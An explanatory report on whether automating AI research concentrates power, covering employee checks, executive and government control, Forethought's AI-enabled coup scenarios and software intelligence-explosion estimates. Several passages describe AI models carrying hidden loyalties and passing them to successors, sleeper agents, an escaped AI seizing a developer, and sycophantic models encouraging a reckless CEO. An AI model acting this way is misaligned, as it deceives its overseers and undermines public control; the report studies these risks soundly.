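# Whether automating AI production concentrates power: the arguments, the evidence and the decisions that matter

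## What it means to automate AI production

AI production is all the work that goes into making a working AI system: research, engineering, data preparation, and training, testing and releasing the model. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies once relied on people for nearly all of this work, but they now give a growing share of it to AI systems. Some plan to automate much more of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

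The people who build AI also know what their employer is building, and they can argue about it, refuse to work on it or tell someone outside. Informed people disagree about whether automation leaves fewer people with this influence, and about the separate question of whether it produces better AI.

### From a research question to a released model

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts as it processes enormous amounts of data. Long before training starts, a senior researcher decides which ideas deserve staff time and computing power, and which projects to drop. An AI system can take over part of this work by proposing or ranking ideas, though that is still some way from deciding what the research should achieve. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted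 which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

The next step is to design an experiment to answer the chosen question, which means deciding what to vary, what to hold fixed and which comparison would settle the matter. Running the experiment may only require starting a program, or it may require spreading the job over many machines and watching for failures. Given a goal, an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions on a computer by itself) can do both, as well as sort the results and draw the charts. A person doing the same work decides along the way which results look wrong and which deserve another experiment.

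Every step depends on code. Engineers write and debug programs, and colleagues review the changes before they enter the company's shared codebase. AI can do both jobs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude, the company's model, to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the machines. Claude found the one debugging setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would have taken a person two to three days. Claude also automatically reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws.

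Preparing data means collecting text and other material, discarding what is bad, and grading sample answers so the model can learn from the grades. Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, now do much of this filtering and grading. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes an employee at a frontier developer who used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made alone. These environments are practice tasks in which a model learns by trial and error.

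Training has always been automatic in one sense, since nobody sets the parameters by hand. But people still choose the settings, start the run, watch it and step in when it goes wrong. Chan and colleagues report that monitoring a large run involves rules of thumb and improvised fixes, and that there is still limited data on how well AI helps with it.

Staff then test what the model can do and how it behaves. They design and run the tests and try to explain unexpected results. AI can write test questions, grade the answers and search thousands of transcripts for patterns. Someone who reads only the AI's summary of the transcripts knows less about the model than someone who has read them, even if the summary is accurate.

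To release a model, someone has to decide whether it goes out, to whom and with what restrictions, and engineers then have to keep the service running. AI agents can do much of the engineering while people still make the decision. OpenAI said that in September 2026 people there still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Toner and colleagues found that developers often use a new model in their own research before the public sees it. This internal deployment turns the production chain into a loop, because the newest model helps to build the next one.

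Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the same chain into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch says AI systems might not need to write memos summarising their findings if they can pass information to one another in other ways. But such memos are one way people in a company find out what is going on.

### Assisting, carrying out and directing

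Tasks can be automated to very different degrees. Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5 by how the work is divided between the AI and the person, though its researchers describe the ratings as quite subjective.

| Rating | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | All of the task |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works much as before |
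| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives the work and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large pieces | Directs closely, makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

A coarser division is more useful for questions of influence. AI assists when a person does the task and uses the system to do it faster or better. It carries out a task when a person specifies the goal and the system works out how to reach it. It sets the direction when it decides which goals are worth pursuing. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between the assignments it gives employees as they gain experience. A newcomer is told to fix a broken export button, a more experienced employee has to find out why the network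 slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 illustrates the boundary between carrying out research and directing it. The company gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, over 800 cumulative hours and with about $18,000 of computing. Carrying out the research was highly automated, since the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people still directed it by picking the problem and writing the scoring rubric. The result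 did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

In Epoch AI's scale, "leads" describes how a task gets done once somebody has asked for it, so an AI system can lead a task without setting the company's direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) explains that when Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of its AI research and development, the company means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. An AI system would set a company's direction only if it reached the top of the scale on the tasks under "decide" and people acted on its decisions without reconsidering them.

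There is similar confusion about recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) points out that some companies use the term for any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others use it only for a fully autonomous process. So one company can announce that the process has begun while another says it is years away, even though they may agree on the facts.

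### Good's argument and the two questions in it

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic account of where this could lead. He argued that a machine far better than every human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design machines better than itself. Those machines could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

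Good's optimism about such a machine depended on it being docile enough to tell "us" how to keep it under control. But "us" is ambiguous, because a machine can be perfectly docile towards the five people who give it instructions and of no use to anyone who wants to restrain them. Good's argument merges the questions of how fast AI improves and who controls the improvement, and answering one does not settle the other.

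How much automation speeds up AI research is a separate question from how many people understand the research and have a say in it. Suppose a company replaces 900 of its 1,000 researchers with AI systems that together work exactly as fast as the 900 did. The pace of research stays the same, but nine-tenths of the people who knew what the company was doing are gone. Now suppose instead that AI doubles the pace of research while the company hires more people to choose projects and check results, so more people have a say. Chan and colleagues make the same distinction when they propose measuring AI progress separately from oversight, by which they mean understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it.

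Speed can still affect control. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, argues that power would gather with the owners of AI chips and algorithms if better software alone could drive the acceleration, but would spread more widely across industry if new chip factories were also needed.

### Influence, power and where they concentrate

Influence is the ability to affect decisions, including by giving advice, refusing to take part or disclosing what is going on. Power, in the strict sense used here, is influence that others can no longer check or take away. A chief executive has a great deal of influence but very little power in this sense if her board can dismiss her, her engineers can refuse an order and a court can block her plans. She would gain power if those restraints stopped working, even if her orders stayed the same. Influence can therefore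 concentrate without becoming power, but each person who loses influence is one fewer who could restrain those who still have it.

Concentration can happen at three levels, and it is possible to imagine each without the others.

Concentration of power inside a company means that fewer people know about, or have a say in, what one AI developer does. If five equally strong developers each automated their research, the number of people with a real say in each might fall from a thousand to twenty. Power would then be more concentrated within each company, but customers would still have five suppliers to choose from, and the wider public would keep its economic and political weight if AI left most jobs and wages outside the industry alone.

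Concentration among developers means that fewer companies or states can build the most capable AI. This could happen without influence narrowing within a company or across the population. For example, one company might become the only developer at the frontier but keep thousands of researchers who argue over every release, while its products raise wages across the economy and elected governments still regulate it.

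Across society, power becomes more concentrated when a smaller share of the population has any economic or political influence. This could happen even if ten developers, each with a large staff that often disagreed, competed fiercely to sell systems that do most paid work. Competition would keep the price of AI low, but employers might still not need most people.

In practice, one kind may well encourage another, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A standard measure from economics shows how easily one can occur without another.

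### The effective number of firms

A plain count of companies treats a giant and a start-up alike. The effective number of firms corrects for size. Write each firm's market share as a fraction, square the shares, add the squares and divide 1 by the sum:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If four developers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the market, the squares of their shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. These add up to 0.30, and 1 divided by 0.30 is about 3.3, so the market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 firms of equal size. Four firms with 25 per cent each would give exactly 4. If one firm had 97 per cent and the other three had 1 per cent each, the result would be about 1.06, which is close to a monopoly.

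The formula uses only market shares, so it does not measure how many people make decisions inside each firm. Suppose that 1,000 people in each of the four companies have a real say in what it builds, and that automation cuts this to ten in each. The total falls from 4,000 people to 40, but if the market shares stay the same, the effective number of firms stays at 3.3. Now suppose instead that the two smallest companies merge and keep everybody. The shares become 40, 30 and 30 per cent, and the effective number of firms falls to about 2.9, although the same 4,000 people still have their say.

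The result also depends on whether the shares are of sales, users or computing power. None of these directly measures who can build the most capable AI. A developer with a tenth of the sales might be using the world's best model internally.

### Where opinions divide

There are four common views of how automation will affect who has influence. The first is that it removes the employees whose knowledge and consent now act as a check on AI companies. The second is that self-accelerating research gives a single developer a lead that rivals cannot close. The third is that the population at large could lose its bargaining power once AI does the work that employers and governments need from people. The fourth disagrees with the other three and expects influence to stay spread out.

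Much of the disagreement is about facts: how much AI companies still depend on their staff, how much AI speeds up their research, whether the leading developers are increasing their lead, and whether outsiders can see enough of what happens inside these companies to check it. People who agreed on all of these facts could still disagree about whether one developer under firm control would be safer than several in competition.

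## The view that automation removes the people who check AI companies

AI companies cannot build a model without their employees, so they have to pay some attention to their employees' objections. Some people worry that this will stop being true as AI systems take over the work, and that the few people left in charge will answer to hardly anyone.

This claim is about power becoming concentrated inside a company, so it does not depend on faster research or on one developer pulling ahead. It also does not require anyone to want more power.

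### Why companies would do without their staff

AI researchers are very expensive to employ. Once a company has trained an AI system to do their work, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, at any hour. The most capable models cost more to train every year, and they can be expensive to run when they work at length on a hard problem. But once a model has learned a task, the cost of doing it usually falls fast, as engineers find more efficient methods and train smaller models to imitate the larger one. An AI system that costs as much as an engineer when it first matches her abilities may cost far less soon afterwards.

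People may also hinder the work. A chess player who overrules a strong chess program now usually makes its play worse. If the same becomes true of AI research, a company that insists on human approval for every experiment will spend more and get slower, poorer work.

A company could decide to bear that cost, out of loyalty to its staff or because it values their scrutiny. This would be harder while competitors moved ahead, and shareholders might call it irresponsible. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, argues that little would hold executives back, since they have wide latitude in running their companies.

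An AI company's employees could lose most of their influence even if its headcount stayed the same or rose. A researcher who used to run experiments might instead read a weekly summary of what the AI agents did. She keeps her job, but she no longer sees the strange result that would have worried her, and nobody waits for her agreement before starting the next experiment.

### What employees know and whom they tell

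Some of the scrutiny employees provide is official, such as reviewing code or approving a release, but much of it is informal. An engineer who receives an odd instruction asks a colleague about it. Researchers' friends at other companies and former teachers at universities pick up a rough idea of what is going on. Lawyers, marketing staff and account managers learn about the product by talking to the people who build it, so replacing those people with AI would leave the remaining staff knowing less about it.

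Boards, investors, auditors, regulators and journalists already know much less about an AI company than its managers do, and they rely heavily on records and reports that employees compile. If AI systems instead kept the logs, analysed the results and wrote the incident reports on the instructions of a few executives, these records could leave out the important facts even if every statement in them were true. The executives might believe they were acting responsibly, for example if they feared that the government would misuse the technology if it knew what the company had.

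Internal deployment makes the problem worse, because customers can't check a model they never use. Such a model might have goals that its developers did not intend, and it could affect the design of its successors. Or a handful of people could use it for abilities that nobody outside the company knew existed. The employees who work with the model are best placed to notice either problem.

It matters a great deal how many of them there are. Suppose that each person who knows about a wrongful project has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of n people exposes it is

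P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

A small group might keep a secret that a large team could not. If each person who knows the secret has a 1 per cent chance of speaking up, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 95 per cent with 300 people and about 5 per cent with five. Even if each of the five were ten times as likely to speak up, the chance would rise only to 41 per cent. This calculation is only an illustration, because the 1 per cent figure is invented and real colleagues influence one another.

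### Why the people in charge might not stay there

Research directors, senior executives and perhaps a few government officials would probably keep their roles longest. Relying on so few people is risky even if all of them are trustworthy. If a single leader makes all the important decisions, anyone who deceives, blackmails or replaces her gains control of the whole company. Threatening or bribing one person is much easier than threatening or bribing a thousand, and more people have a reason to try as the position becomes more valuable.

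The leaders of AI companies already fight over control. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company a few months later. Whoever won such a fight at an automated company would control a workforce that would not resign in protest.

A rival executive, a politician or even an AI system that has escaped human control could eventually win control of the company. A frontier developer's computers and customers would be very useful to such an AI system. Influence over the company could then turn into power over other people, for example through AI that watches far more of them than any police force could, automated weapons, or control of services the economy depends on. People who hold this view doubt that whoever ended up in charge would deserve to be. Others think one of today's AI company leaders could gather that much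 power, keep it and use it wisely.

Governments are supposed to restrain AI companies, but they could also take them over. A government that seized an AI company today would get the computers and the models, but it would still need the researchers, who could refuse to work for it. Employees of technology companies have often objected to military uses of their work. If AI systems did the research, the government could take over the whole operation at once. It might have sound national security reasons, but a few officials would then hold the unchecked influence that the executives had held before.

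### Hidden loyalties

The most troubling use of such influence would be to corrupt the AI systems. A company's models might advise civil servants, business leaders and clergy in many countries. Its chief executive, out of greed or because of a threat, might want the models to favour her interests whenever it matters. Making them do so would give them a hidden loyalty, which is a disposition to serve a particular person or group without others knowing.

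At a company that relies on its staff, dozens or hundreds of people know something about each major release, and several look at even a small change. If the chief executive wanted to make a change they would object to, she would have to recruit or deceive many of them. If AI systems did all the work and followed her orders, she might not need anyone else.

Forethought's researchers thought in April 2025 that it would be hard to secretly build a loyalty into a prominent model, because this would take a great deal of technical work and the deception that developers could train into a model at the time was basic and easy to discover. They expect it to become easier because more capable systems could conceal a loyalty better and automation would remove the people who might notice someone adding it.

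They also distinguish a hidden loyalty from a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it receives particular inputs. An AI system with a hidden loyalty would behave more like a spy, doing its official job while looking for chances to help its real master, including in situations the master had not foreseen.

Such a loyalty could also spread. If disloyal AI systems helped build the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on, and later generations could do the same, until disloyal systems were working in a government or an army. Forethought's researchers point out that an army could test a system thoroughly before buying it and still be too late, because the developer's own AI systems might already have put great effort into making it pass.

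The evidence for all this is limited. Researchers have deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a particular signal appears and then do something else. These experiments show that a model can conceal a behaviour, but not that a chief executive could give a widely used model a flexible, lasting loyalty without anyone finding out. Detection methods will also improve, and the outcome may depend on whether the auditors have AI as good as the company's.

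Which orders an engineer's AI replacement would obey also matters. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but managers persuade the company that this would hurt productivity. Later the system obeys an order to give its successor a hidden loyalty, because the order is not illegal. A system that refused such orders would also be a check on the chief executive, though she might be able to have it retrained if nobody else was watching.

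### A reckless plan that nobody challenges

A leader could also do great harm without deceiving anyone. Suppose a company is about to build an AI system that surpasses people at almost everything and acts on its own. Somebody has to decide what the system should aim for. People have suggested many ambitious goals, and some would be disastrous if the system pursued them.

The chief executive is convinced that she has found the right one. She stops listening to critics and asks her AI systems for their opinion instead. Language models are known to tell users what they want to hear, so they may encourage her. She goes ahead, and people outside the company know too little to intervene. Alternatively, she may understand the danger and accept it because she expects an enormous reward.

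If she depended on her staff, she would have to persuade them. Some would find mistakes in the plan, and others might notice that she was exhausted or unwell and tell her to rest. Employees do not need much courage to do this, since pointing out a mistake is easier than exposing a crime.

This seems more likely than the hidden loyalty case. It requires only a confident leader and a lack of people who can slow her down, not a conspiracy or a new method of concealment. However, it assumes that the staff would notice the mistake she missed.

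### What seizing a country has required until now

The same reasoning applies to governments, where it has a much longer history. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out his orders and workers to keep the economy going. Forethought argues that this dependence has been one of the main limits on rulers' power. Soldiers have often refused to take part in coups, for example, and whistleblowers have made it riskier for companies to break the law.

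One of its examples is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The third official in line carried out the order, but the public had learned from the two refusals that something was badly wrong, and Nixon resigned ten months later. An obedient AI system would have dismissed the prosecutor, and the public would not have had that warning.

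Forethought describes three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey them alone ("singular loyalty"). Someone could plant hidden loyalties in the AI systems that an army or a government uses. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. The three can reinforce one another, since a person with the best AI would find it easier to hide a loyalty.

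The researchers also think that many of the people who might seize power are opportunists who would never plan a coup but might take an easy chance at one. If so, it would be dangerous to create such chances even for leaders who have no desire to seize power today.

People have seized power without everyone's cooperation. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have been enough when the rest of the army stayed out of it. Reluctant soldiers and officials are a much stronger barrier in established democracies, where coups have been rare and a plotter would normally have to win over or neutralise far more people. Established democracies would therefore lose the most protection if AI systems replaced those soldiers and officials.

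Someone who controlled an AI company would also need much more to control a country. Forethought says that all three dangers require AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025, and that singular and hidden loyalties become dangerous only once governments or armies rely on AI. Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Tom Davidson of Forethought, puts the likelihood of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years at about 10 per cent. This is a considered guess, since there have been no such coups from which to calculate a rate.

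### How often employees have stopped anything

If employees rarely change what AI companies do, replacing them would remove less than the argument supposes. The record is mixed.

Employees had their greatest success at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

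This shows that the staff of a frontier developer can reverse a major decision. But they used their influence to reinstate a chief executive after the board that oversaw him had dismissed him. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares, which his dismissal had put at risk. If AI systems had been doing their work, the board could have ignored the revolt. Automation might then have strengthened the board's check on the chief executive, provided the systems took their orders from the board and not from him.

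Employees have had less success opposing military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and Google dropped its promise in 2025. In 2019 some Microsoft employees demanded that the company cancel a contract to supply the US Army with headsets, and Microsoft refused. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract.

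Disclosure has sometimes worked better than protest. In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The company quickly abandoned the practice. That month Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned and said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. His resignation drew attention to the problem, but OpenAI still broke up his team.

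Employees sometimes leave an AI company to compete with it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements about its direction and started their own company in 2021. This gave OpenAI a rival with different priorities, though it did not stop OpenAI. The founders could do this because they knew how to build advanced models, and researchers may gradually lose that knowledge if AI does the work instead.

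These cases suggest that employees can seldom veto a decision. They can delay it, make it harder to carry out or make it public, but a determined management can often outlast a protest. Public cases leave out much of employees' influence, however, such as when an engineer talks her manager out of a bad idea or an executive never proposes a plan because she knows her staff would hate it. Nobody knows how common this is, so the public record cannot show how much protection automation would remove.

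### Whether the staff would object at all

People who join an AI company often believe in its mission, and they usually own shares in it. Those who come to disagree tend to leave, so the people who remain increasingly agree with one another. A large staff of this kind may therefore be a much weaker check on the company than its size suggests.

The earlier calculation assumed that each person decides independently. Suppose instead that there is a 50 per cent chance that everybody shares the leader's mistaken belief, in which case nobody objects. The chance that someone speaks up among 300 people then falls from 95 to about 48 per cent, and hiring more people could not raise it above 50. Among five people it falls from 5 to about 2.5 per cent. Even with groupthink, the larger group is still almost twenty times as likely to contain someone who objects.

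Defenders of the argument add that the stranger or more immoral a plan is, the more likely a team is to reject it. This is plausible for a plan proposed all at once, but less convincing when a company reaches it through many small steps, each of which looks reasonable to people who accepted the one before. An outsider may then be more useful than another hundred employees.

If a company chose a few people for their independence, they could also check it better than a large staff who all think alike. And companies might hire more people to check the work of AI systems, or use other AI systems to check it. The argument is about what happens if companies let the existing staff go and put nothing in their place.

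### Whether executives depend on other people anyway

Even a chief executive with no employees would need money, computers and customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from larger companies, and an automated developer would depend on those computers even more than developers do now, because they would also do the work of its employees. A cloud provider could halt it by cutting off access. Investors could refuse to fund the next model, and customers could switch to a competitor.

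AI companies' dependence on cloud providers and investors is a serious objection to the idea that a handful of executives would answer to nobody, but it applies to some companies more than others. Google owns its data centres and can pay for AI research out of its other profits, so no cloud provider or group of investors has as much power over Google DeepMind. A smaller developer could also become less dependent on them as its revenue grew.

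These outsiders' interests may also differ from the public's. Shareholders who push a company to replace its staff are unlikely to object when it does. At a cloud provider, a few executives might decide whether to cut off a customer, so influence would have moved from a thousand researchers to another small group.

Microsoft's part in the OpenAI crisis shows that outside pressure on an AI company can depend heavily on the company's employees. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, yet its most effective move was to offer jobs to Altman and his colleagues. The offer was a threat because OpenAI could not function without them. If AI systems had been doing the research, Microsoft would have needed to threaten to withhold computing power instead, and carrying out that threat would also have cut off services that its own customers used.

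Investors, suppliers and customers can also act only on what they know. A cloud provider can see that a developer is using a lot of computing power, and it might ask questions before a reckless project went ahead. It would be unlikely to spot a hidden loyalty, which need not change the computing power used, the price of the product or the quality of most of its answers. The people who read the code and training data are the most likely to find one, and companies are now handing that work over to AI.

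## The view that self-accelerating research gives one developer a lasting lead

Competition is also a check on AI companies. If a developer raises its prices or takes reckless risks, customers can switch to a competitor and governments can do without it, as long as another developer's models are about as good. Some people think automation could remove this check too. Once AI systems can improve AI software by themselves, a developer that is slightly ahead might improve its models faster than the others, until none of them could catch up.

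Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*).

### How better software could speed up research

In this argument, "software" means everything that improves AI without more or better chips, including a model's design, training method and training data, and the programs that let it use tools. Better software speeds up AI research, which yields better software. This software feedback loop can run on the chips a company already has.

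Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI systems could do all of this research. The amount of research would jump at once, because training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. A company with enough chips to train such a model in early 2025 could probably have used them afterwards to run hundreds of thousands of copies, and Eth and Davidson expected this number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first systems might think very inefficiently. If one needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

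Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software was already doubling about every six months, and they guess that full automation might shorten this to a month or two. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

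They illustrate this with a simple model that measures research in papers. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair will need three months. If the one after that takes 18, there will be four researchers by then, and they will need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the pair will finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

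The balance between the two effects is called the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. A new ability counts as a doubling if it raises the AI systems' output as much as doubling their efficiency would.

Write S for the level of the software and R for all the research effort so far. By the definition of r, S grows in proportion to R^r, so doubling S requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before it. But the previous doubling also doubled the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so the effort arrives twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes this many times as long as the one before:

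2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if r is below 1, each takes longer. Even if r is below 1, progress could be fast for a while. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in just under a year.

### Two rivals three months apart

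Suppose two developers automate their research, one starting three months before the other, and each needs six months for its first doubling. When the second developer starts, the leader is halfway through its first doubling, so the gap is 0.5 doublings. The table shows what happens next, assuming steady progress within each doubling.

| | r = 2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's first doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
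| Second | 4.2 months | 7.1 months |
| Third | 3.0 months | 8.5 months |
| Fourth | 2.1 months | 10.1 months |
| Rival's doublings when the leader completes its fourth | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Gap at that point | 1.3 doublings | 0.3 doublings |

At r = 2, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's when the rival starts, and about 2.5 times as efficient by the end of the leader's fourth doubling. At r = 0.8, the advantage shrinks from 1.4 to about 1.2 times.

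In both cases the rival reaches every level of software exactly three months after the leader did, and r affects only how much progress the leader makes in those three months. Acceleration alone therefore can't make a lead permanent. When the leader runs out of improvements, the rival will catch up three months later, unless the leader has used its advantage to prevent it.

The example also assumes that the two companies have equally strong feedback loops, that neither gets more chips and that neither copies the other. A rival with half as many chips would take twice as long for each doubling, so it would fall further behind even at r = 0.8. If a rival could copy the leader's methods, it might stay close even at r = 2. The three-month lag is invented, and the real gaps between developers may be larger or smaller.

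Training time could also invalidate the calculation. Developers take about three months to train a new frontier model, which is longer than the leader's fourth doubling at r = 2. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could improve a model without training a new one from scratch, and that better software would also shorten training. If software made training thirty times as efficient, a company could finish in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective computing into the model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it, though they regard this as an open question.

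### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Their main evidence is a study by Epoch AI of programs that recognise images. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train such a program to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who published papers on the subject. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4.

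Epoch's central estimates of r for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic puzzles, with 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of finding the best way to allocate resources) and 1.6 for how efficiently AI systems learn by trial and error. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compare a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year with growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. The comparison suggests an r of about 4, but they warn against putting much weight on it.

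Eth and Davidson think these figures miss some sources of progress, such as new abilities and improvements that developers make after training, each of which might raise r by as much as a factor of two. Their best guess is therefore between 1 and 4. But the historical gains came while researchers were getting more computing power every year, and a software explosion would have to happen without that growth. When they allow for this, their range falls to between 0.5 and 2, which includes both outcomes in the table.

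Later work has not narrowed the range much. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of recent AI progress into one year. The paper's central estimate of r, which Forethought cites, is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r is 1.2, the gap in the example above would grow only from 0.5 to about 0.7 doublings. A leader would therefore pull far ahead only if r were well above 1.2 or if it had some other advantage, such as more chips.

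r also cannot stay above 1 forever. There must be some limit to what a fixed number of chips can do, and r falls to zero as software approaches it. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Forethought's rough estimate is that software could become a trillion times as efficient before reaching it, which would leave a lot of room for progress to accelerate.

### Who would hold power in different kinds of explosion

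Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two feedback loops that could arise in AI production besides the one in software. In one, AI designs better chips, taking over research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. In the other, robots build and run the chip factories and mine the raw materials.

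Forethought expects companies to automate software research first, because it happens entirely on computers and AI companies can see exactly how their own staff do it. Much of the knowledge needed to design chips passes from one specialist to another and is harder to turn into training data. Building factories also requires advanced robots. If automating software research were enough to cause an intelligence explosion, the explosion would probably be over before automated chip design and factory building had much effect. If it were not enough, automating those as well might still cause one.

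| Loops needed | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who would control it | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train new models | About 50% | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms, mostly in the United States | Potentially very high |
| Software and chip design | Many months to produce new chips | About 75% | The same owners, with some influence for chip suppliers in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Lower |
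| Software, chip design and chip production | Years to build factories | About 90% | Also owners of mines, construction firms and energy, including in China and the Gulf states | Lowest |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. The pattern is more informative than the percentages. An explosion that needs only software is the least likely to keep accelerating, but it would concentrate power the most, because a company that could improve its AI a thousandfold without buying another chip would need very little from anyone else.

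The wider explosions might not spread power very far. ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. Having to bargain with them would be a real check on a developer, but it would spread power to only a few more companies.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly and then slows down, and further progress has to wait for new chips and factories. The leader would then have much better AI than anyone else, but the others would have time to catch up. What the leader did in the meantime would matter a great deal.

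### How a temporary lead could become permanent

The usual term for such a lead is a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its owner to take over the world. He argued that a lead of a few months might be enough if AI improved very fast, because the leader could use the time to stop every competing project. The result would be a "singleton", his term for a single authority that nobody could challenge.

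Military force is the most obvious way to make a lead last. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the *Situational Awareness* essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences. The US-led coalition had roughly equal numbers at best, but its weapons were 20 or 30 years more advanced. It defeated Iraq in a 100-hour ground war and lost only 292 people.

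A developer three months ahead would have such an advantage only if technology advanced extremely fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a three-month lead is equivalent to two and a half years of ordinary progress, which would be unlikely to decide a war between great powers. At a hundred times, it is equivalent to 25 years. The leader would also need time to build factories and turn its discoveries into working weapons. Even then, a country with nuclear weapons, which Iraq lacked, might deter a much more advanced opponent unless that opponent found a way to disable them.

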